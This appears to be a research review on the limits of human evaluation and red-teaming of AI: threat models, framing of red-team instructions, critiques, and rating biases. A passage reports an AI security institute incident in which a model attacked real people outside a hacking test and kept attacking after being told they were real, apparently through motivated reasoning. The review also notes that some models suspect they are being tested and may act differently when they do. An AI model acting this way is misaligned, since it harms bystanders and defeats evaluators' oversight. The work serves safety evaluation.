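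People in the lie detection experiment doubted the more accurate AI less, but the difference was much too small. If they averaged the AI's scores with their own views, the results imply that they gave its scores roughly 60% of the weight when it was right 89% of the time and 40% when it was right 54% of the time. They should have given the more accurate AI much more weight than that and the less accurate one almost none.

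## Do assumptions about failure narrow what red teams find?

A red-teamer who never thinks to look for a failure gets no output to judge, unlike an evaluator, who has at least read the answer they wrongly reject.

### How assumptions become coverage

A red-teaming exercise usually starts from a threat model, which sets out the harms the organisers worry about and who might cause them. The organisers then choose testers, give them instructions and decide what counts as a successful attack. All these choices depend on somebody's idea of how the system could fail.

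Suppose a company red-teams a homework chatbot because it worries that students will look for violent or sexual content. It hires adult testers, gives them a list of forbidden topics and scores a success whenever a reply contains something forbidden. The chatbot also tends to agree with children who insist on a wrong answer. An adult tester has no reason to insist that 7 × 8 is 54, and even if one did, the scoring would miss the problem because the reply would contain nothing forbidden.

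The chance of finding a failure is roughly

chance that somebody tries the right kind of prompt × chance that the failure then appears × chance that the scoring counts it.

If these are 20%, 50% and 10%, the company has a 1% chance of finding the problem. Perfect scoring would raise this to 10%. Ten times as many prompts about forbidden topics would hardly change it.

Some red-teaming exercises focus on lists of words. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. One had tested a government-developed chatbot using a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, writing prompts to see whether the bot would repeat any of them. Another, at a social media company, said the team discussed only its assigned keywords. A misleading reply that avoided the listed words would pass both tests.

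Testers' beliefs can narrow the search further. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study relied on a few simple program tests. Someone who assumes that AI and people have difficulty with the same tasks may try only tasks that people find hard.

### Which failures come to mind

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 to find out which failures people think of unprompted (*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, 2026). They wrote 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, covering 12 kinds of failure. Many of the scenarios came from reported incidents, and eight AI experts checked which failures they illustrated.

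Each participant read one scenario. About half saw only the situation, such as asking Waso for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and described something that could go wrong. The others also read what went wrong, in this case a recipe containing nuts, and judged how likely it was.

Participants who had to think of a failure themselves mentioned poor output, such as robotic or biased text, in 27.8% of their answers and hallucinations in 26.7%. Only two of the 24 scenarios were mainly about hallucination. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, developers' misuse of data, or companies' failure to explain what a model can't do. Li and colleagues conclude that people know about the failures they can see in a chatbot's output but often overlook those that start with how a company designs or releases it.

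People could still recognise failures they seldom thought of themselves. When scenarios described the failures, participants generally rated those caused by users as more likely than other kinds. Everyone who read about students having Waso write their essays thought this very likely. A red team that asks testers only for their own ideas may therefore miss failures that the same testers would take seriously if they saw them on a list.

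People may have known about failures they left out of their survey answers. Li and colleagues asked for only one thing that could go wrong, and malicious use might have been many people's second answer. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, which the researchers admit may have discouraged people from imagining users as the problem.

Professional red-teamers may have the opposite blind spot and be more likely to miss what happens to ordinary users who mean no harm. Some of those Ren and colleagues interviewed described their job as standing in for hackers, so they would think of malicious use first. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have given red-teamers the same survey.

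### Vague aims and unwelcome findings

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six early exercises on models including GPT-4 and the first version of Claude. They found that asking testers to find anything harmful often didn't prevent a narrow search. Some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and harms that took longer to produce could remain untested.

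Expert teams had more time and explored their chosen risks in more detail, but the choice of experts affected which risks they explored. When language models generated the attacks, a classifier flagged offensive replies, but its training examples covered only some kinds of offence. Feffer and colleagues also found no agreed standard for what red-teaming should cover or how to report it. They warned that treating red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern comes close to "security theater".

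Some of this is due to time limits rather than folk theories, since a tester may know about a difficult failure and still test for an easy one.

Organisations can also narrow what a red team finds by not wanting to hear about flaws, even when the testers can imagine them. In the interviews by Ren and colleagues, 11 people said that red-teaming began only after the software was built, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. One team found such a flaw in a weather-prediction system, and angry managers ordered the team to stop.

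Other interviewees described beliefs closer to folk theories. One said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs that follow from the training, and become less creative. Another recalled a manager telling testers to skip any attack already documented online, since the engineers "would have fixed it already". That instruction kept the testers from checking the manager's belief about how the system fails.

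More than half of the interviewees had done red-teaming for under a year. Their accounts explain why searches were narrow, but the researchers had no independent list of failures to compare with what the teams found.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the usual threat model causes red teams to miss failures. Testers concentrate on flaws in a single model, but some failures arise only when models, users and other software interact. They point out that military red-teaming was meant to challenge assumptions. After Israeli analysts failed to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the system needs AI at all. They don't test whether this would uncover more failures, but it would raise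 questions that testing a finished model leaves out.

### Changing the testers or their instructions

Researchers could measure how much assumptions matter by varying either the testers or their instructions, keeping the other as constant as possible, and comparing the kinds of failure the testers find. No published experiment appears to have done this with enough human red-teamers to give a clear answer.

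*PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes one attempt to change testers' point of view. Eleven practitioners revised attack prompts by hand, then with categories, and finally by adopting personas. Everyone used the methods in this order, so any advantage of the personas could have come from practice. There were also too few people for most numerical comparisons.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with AI testers in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They took instructions from five real exercises with human testers and rewrote each one for three types of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. Each version named the harm at one of three levels of detail, making 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in total. The attacker and its method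 stayed the same.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very specifically than when they fell in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Success rates were higher with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones.

The finding about level of detail is stronger because the researchers varied detail deliberately. Length, examples and definitions varied mostly because the five original texts did, and those texts differed in other ways too. As Feffer and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't surprising that wording affects an AI tester. People might react differently.

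The paper concludes that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". This is plausible, but the experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of failure they revealed. For example, instructions that led to 90% success on one harm would give narrower coverage than instructions that led to 40% success on each of three harms.

Recruiting more varied testers is another way to widen the search. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that repeating an exercise with the same sort of team may add little. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an American exercise that was open to any adult resident and enrolled 457 people, and one in Singapore that covered nine countries and languages.

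A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each tester has a 10% chance of thinking to look for a certain failure. If ten testers think independently, the chance that at least one looks for it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If they all share the same assumptions, it is still 10%. Real teams are probably somewhere in between. The open American exercise used more varied testers, but it still asked them to make three models break as many rules as possible, so a failure that broke no rule would not have counted.

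### When evaluators test their own explanation

Evaluators' assumptions about why a failure happened also affect what they test next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, checked one such assumption after an incident in July 2026.

During a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people who were not involved in the test. AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, and had expected their training to prevent this behaviour. "Previously, it was not clear that such instructions were necessary", the institute explained, as quoted by Cyber Daily. It discovered the incident after its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

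In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", as if they were simulated characters in the exercise. This suggested a fairly reassuring explanation, that the model attacked only because it thought nobody real would suffer. If so, it should stop once it learned that the target was real.

AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, tried to learn why the model had behaved this way. In the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe replaying the scenario in a simulation without internet access. They restarted the model just before the attack and inserted into the summary of its earlier work up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the target.

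With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The reassuring explanation therefore failed its test, but the replay doesn't rule out that the model's beliefs about the target played a part, because the model sometimes still called him simulated after reading that he was real. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the idea that the target was simulated. However, they had to rely heavily on the model's own stated reasoning, and the replays were also simulations.

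They then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted the final stage of an attack | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

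A red team that counted only attempted attacks would rate GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 as equally safe. But GPT-5.5 might behave worse if attacking were easier. Anthropic's newer models, including Opus 5.5, more often suspected that the scenario was a test of their behaviour, and might act differently if they didn't. Evaluators who dismissed bad behaviour because a model said its surroundings were simulated would leave out failures they had already seen. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence.

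### Can automated testing find what nobody imagined?

Software can try far more prompts than people can, including combinations that no tester would think of. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that automated attackers find more weaknesses than human red-teamers on several benchmarks, faster and more cheaply. Most of the red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed didn't rely on automated tools, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs, but those interviews date from 2025 or earlier.

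The same *Translational Note* points out that a benchmark fixes the harms, types of attack and settings in advance. Automation tests those combinations more thoroughly, but the benchmark can't show whether they match the harms people will encounter in use. The paper compares this with clinical trials that excluded women, where enrolling more men wouldn't have revealed a side effect that occurs only in women.

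Open-ended testing, in which an AI chooses what to try, loosens this restriction. It could find the homework chatbot's habit of agreeing with wrong answers even if nobody had suggested looking for it. But someone still has to decide what counts as a failure, or write instructions for an AI judge that decides. If the judge checks only for forbidden content, it will pass conversations in which the chatbot agrees that 7 × 8 is 54. The transcripts would still exist, so someone who later thought of the problem could search them for it.

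## What makes evaluators' judgments less dependent on these beliefs?

An evaluator who learns that her ideas about AI mistakes are unreliable might trust AI less in general. She would then accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. The table uses invented numbers for an evaluator who judges 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

| Invented situation | False acceptances | False rejections | Total errors |
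|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A warning that AI is often wrong | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Reassurance that AI is usually right | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| A better way of checking | 25 | 10 | 35 |

The warning and the reassurance each reduce one kind of error but increase the other, while the better check reduces both. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes this difference using signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well someone can tell two things apart) from the criterion (how much evidence they require before deciding).

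This tradeoff gets worse as models become more accurate. If 900 of 1,000 answers were right, the same warning would prevent 15 false acceptances but add 135 false rejections.

Many remedies seem to work like the warning. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to an LLM's advice, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages. The 400 participants attempted logic and estimation problems before and after seeing the advice. The changes made people rely less on wrong advice, but generally didn't make them better at choosing when to rely on the LLM.

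### Arguments for and against an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Four were right and four were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct verdict.

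The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's reasoning trace, the long text it produces before answering. The third saw a summary of the trace instead, as users of many commercial chatbots do. The fourth saw an argument, written by a different model, that the answer was correct. The fifth saw arguments for and against it.

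The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The paper also reports the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which I used to calculate the two errors in the table.

| What participants saw | False acceptance | False rejection | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 39.6% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0% | 25.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 34.0% | 43.6% |
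| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 26.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 32.3% | 40.9% |

The argument for the answer made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, though the increase was larger for right ones. A one-sided argument gives reasons to accept an answer even when it is wrong. Someone who sees both sides can compare them, and may notice that the case against a wrong answer is stronger.

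In Palod and colleagues' data, the summary, the full trace and the two-sided explanation all helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although the paper concludes that only the two-sided explanation really did. The summary reduced both false acceptances and false rejections, and the full trace greatly reduced false rejections without increasing false acceptances. Participants who saw the trace were right 60.4% of the time, the same as those who saw the two-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation is still the best choice if accepting a wrong answer is the more serious mistake.

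The evidence is also weak. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, and the main text reports no significance tests. Even if every judgment were independent, a gap as large as the one between 54.2% and 46.9% would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

The clearest result may be that whether people found a trace helpful affected their acceptance of an answer far more than it predicted whether the answer was correct (in lens model terms, cue use was far greater than cue validity). They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. But the paper's figures imply that about 45% of the answers whose traces they found helpful were wrong, compared with 56% of the others.

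An earlier experiment gives less reason for optimism about two-sided arguments. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. All participants could question an older OpenAI model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments did better on questions the model got wrong, but showed no clear overall gain, getting 73% right compared with 69% for the others. The model alone got 75% right, so doubting it was riskier than doubting R1, which was right on only half of the chosen problems.

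### Hiding the source and naming the errors

Not telling raters who wrote an answer is a simple, partial remedy for attribution bias. In Haverals and Martin's literary experiment, readers favored GPT-4's passages more when the source was hidden, but GPT-4 is now an old model. The readers also only stated preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding the source reduces false acceptances or false rejections.

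Another remedy is to have raters look for specific errors instead of giving one overall score. This isn't enough by itself, because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had a list of error types and still marked fewer factual errors in assertive answers.

*SocialArena* (2026), which compares models at role-playing, gave raters detailed criteria and made them justify every preference. The longer answer won only 51% of the time, so raters hardly favoured length. However, the answers were short and differed in length by a median of only three tokens, and the study had no comparison group of raters who worked without the criteria.

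Raters may do better if they know exactly which error to look for. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had people give reviews of computer code separate scores for whether they caught a specified bug, whether they missed serious problems, whether they invented bugs, and how helpful they were overall. Raters agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug. This method requires somebody to have found the bug already.

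### Adjusting rankings for style

Developers can also leave the raters alone and correct their verdicts afterwards. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two chatbots without knowing their names. Their model estimates the chance that answer A wins as

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f × Δ_f), summed over all style features f.

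Here β is a chatbot's rating, Δ_f is how much the two answers differ on a feature f, such as length or bold text, and γ_f is how strongly that difference is linked to winning. The function σ turns the result into a probability. Ranking chatbots by β shows roughly how they would compare if their answers matched on the measured features.

An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning when the other features were held constant, enough to raise an even chance to about 53%. The effect on the ranking was much larger because some chatbots consistently use heavy formatting. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and its GPT-5.3 rose 43.

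It isn't clear that the adjusted ranking is better. Across 38 models, the full adjustment lowered the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, from 0.717 to 0.635. Adjusting for formatting alone made no clear difference on any of the seven benchmarks. Better models may organise their answers more clearly, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues say that separating the two would require an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content, and they recommend publishing both rankings.

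According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the leaderboard of Arena.ai, a large voting site, has shown an adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. But the adjustment can't reveal factual errors that voters missed.

### Planting test answers

A developer needs some answers whose correctness is already known to measure a rater's false acceptances and false rejections. *EduPanel* (2026) describes such a test with an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers mixed planted errors with correct AI output and asked experts how far they agreed with each item. If every item had been an error, an expert who disagreed with everything would have seemed perfect. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct output.

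Noticing an error didn't necessarily change an expert's mind. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing correct output.

The 10% is an average, and the rate may be higher for correct output that looks odd. A developer could test this by planting ordinary-looking and odd-looking answers, with half of each kind right and half wrong, so that the odd ones are no more likely to be wrong. If a rater then rejects 5% of the ordinary-looking right answers and 30% of the odd-looking right answers, she must be reacting to how the answers look.

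Testing fairly how often one rater accepts wrong answers requires planting many of them. If she accepts eight of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. If she accepts 40 of 100, the range is still 31% to 50%. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert were more severe than the model's own errors and harder for people to catch.

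### Checking against evidence

Evaluators who look up a claim should be less influenced by its style, but what they see alongside the evidence also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, compared with 75.1% for an average human rater. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, a majority vote of human raters was more accurate than the fact-checker.

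The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On those 280 sentences, raters with no help were right 71.3% of the time when the fact-checker's verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations scored 79.3% and 64.0%. Seeing this evidence improved accuracy when the fact-checker was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong.

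Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made them clearly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. A rater can simply copy a verdict, but she still has to judge whether a quotation supports the sentence. Jain and colleagues also tested pairs of opposing arguments, one for the sentence being accurate and one against. These neither helped nor hurt, which is another reason for caution about two-sided explanations.

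Researching a question online can strengthen an evaluator's mistaken belief if they have already seen an AI's argument for it. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that confirmation bias led the freelancers to treat anything that supported part of an answer as support for its conclusion. Both OpenAI models they used are now very old.

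Running a program is a stronger check than reading it, but someone still has to choose the inputs. Wen and colleagues' evaluators mostly tried simple inputs, which the trained model's wrong programs often handled correctly. The programmers in the McAleese study could also run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, yet they missed many of the planted bugs. Randomly generated inputs would depend less on a programmer's idea of where the code might fail.

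### Critiques written by AI

A critique can point out an error that the evaluator would never have looked for. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find problems in code. It caught many more planted bugs than experienced programmers, but it also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

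The researchers also had CriticGPT examine answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it found a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers in general. Comparing the two figures overstates the benefit of critiques, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

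Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims, so a developer can reduce missed bugs by accepting more false claims, or the reverse. False alarms matter most when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a critic that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones will flag 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones. A rater who always believes it will reject more than two right answers for every wrong one.

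Critics newer than CriticGPT still raise false alarms. In *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), AI reviewers that received only the text of scientific papers sometimes confidently criticized figures they had never seen. A critique can also narrow a person's attention, as a folk theory does. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports, from a small feasibility study, that a detailed AI critique can influence which issues people notice. An evaluator could reduce this risk by writing down her own verdict before reading the critique.

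### What training can teach

Feedback on a dozen short profiles barely helped participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study, while the frequent ChatGPT users in Russell and colleagues' study were very accurate. Practice explains only part of this difference, because Russell and colleagues had selected those users for their accuracy. The users also judged articles that were much longer than the profiles, and weak cues add up over a long text.

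For example, suppose a telltale phrase appears in 30% of AI paragraphs and 10% of human ones. A reader who judges a single paragraph by this phrase will be right 60% of the time. If she reads ten paragraphs and suspects AI when at least two contain the phrase, she will be right about 79% of the time.

People also need to find out whether a human or an AI wrote what they read. Wang and colleagues cite research in which seeing more human and AI content online didn't make people better at telling the two apart, but Milička and colleagues found that feedback did help Czech readers.

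Feedback also seems to have weakened the misleading belief that human writing is easier to read. Participants' odds of answering correctly were higher when they had found the human passage more readable, by a factor of 7.9 without feedback and 3.4 with it.

Long sessions may undo some of this learning. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 news texts and fell after about 30, as people increasingly called everything fake. But half of the participants judged 12 texts or fewer, so the evidence for the later decline comes from relatively few people.

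Even a reader who always recognises AI text may be no better than others at finding its errors. If an AI wrote every answer, recognising its style doesn't help her find the wrong ones. A word like "delve" would help only if it appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Loth and colleagues asked participants to judge both who wrote each text and whether its content was genuine, but didn't report whether people who were good at one were also good at the other.

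Evaluators probably need practice at finding errors to get better at it. Jain and colleagues' raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy between the first and last rounds of fact-checking, although the better raters may have been more likely to return. By the last round, the search results and quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the fact-checker's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. A remedy may therefore need to be retested as raters gain experience, even if the model stays the same.

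The kind of feedback matters too. Some of Jones and colleagues' participants learned only whether each answer was right. That helps people decide how much to trust an assistant, but it doesn't show an evaluator where the next mistake will be.

General lessons about AI have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that one lesson improved how students used an LLM in a science task, but it cites an earlier experiment in which a short lesson didn't reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene found that training people improved the advice they got from an AI because the AI copied their wrong rankings less directly, though their mistakes still affected its answers.

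Correcting beliefs about failure would be a more direct approach. Dreyfuss and Raux's less human-like interface reduced over-adoption, though it also lowered expectations of the AI in general. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes giving users plain reports on how a model is likely to behave, to correct the way they generalise from one answer to another. The proposal still needs a test, which would have to measure whether the reports help people find more errors without rejecting more right answers, and be repeated when the model changes.
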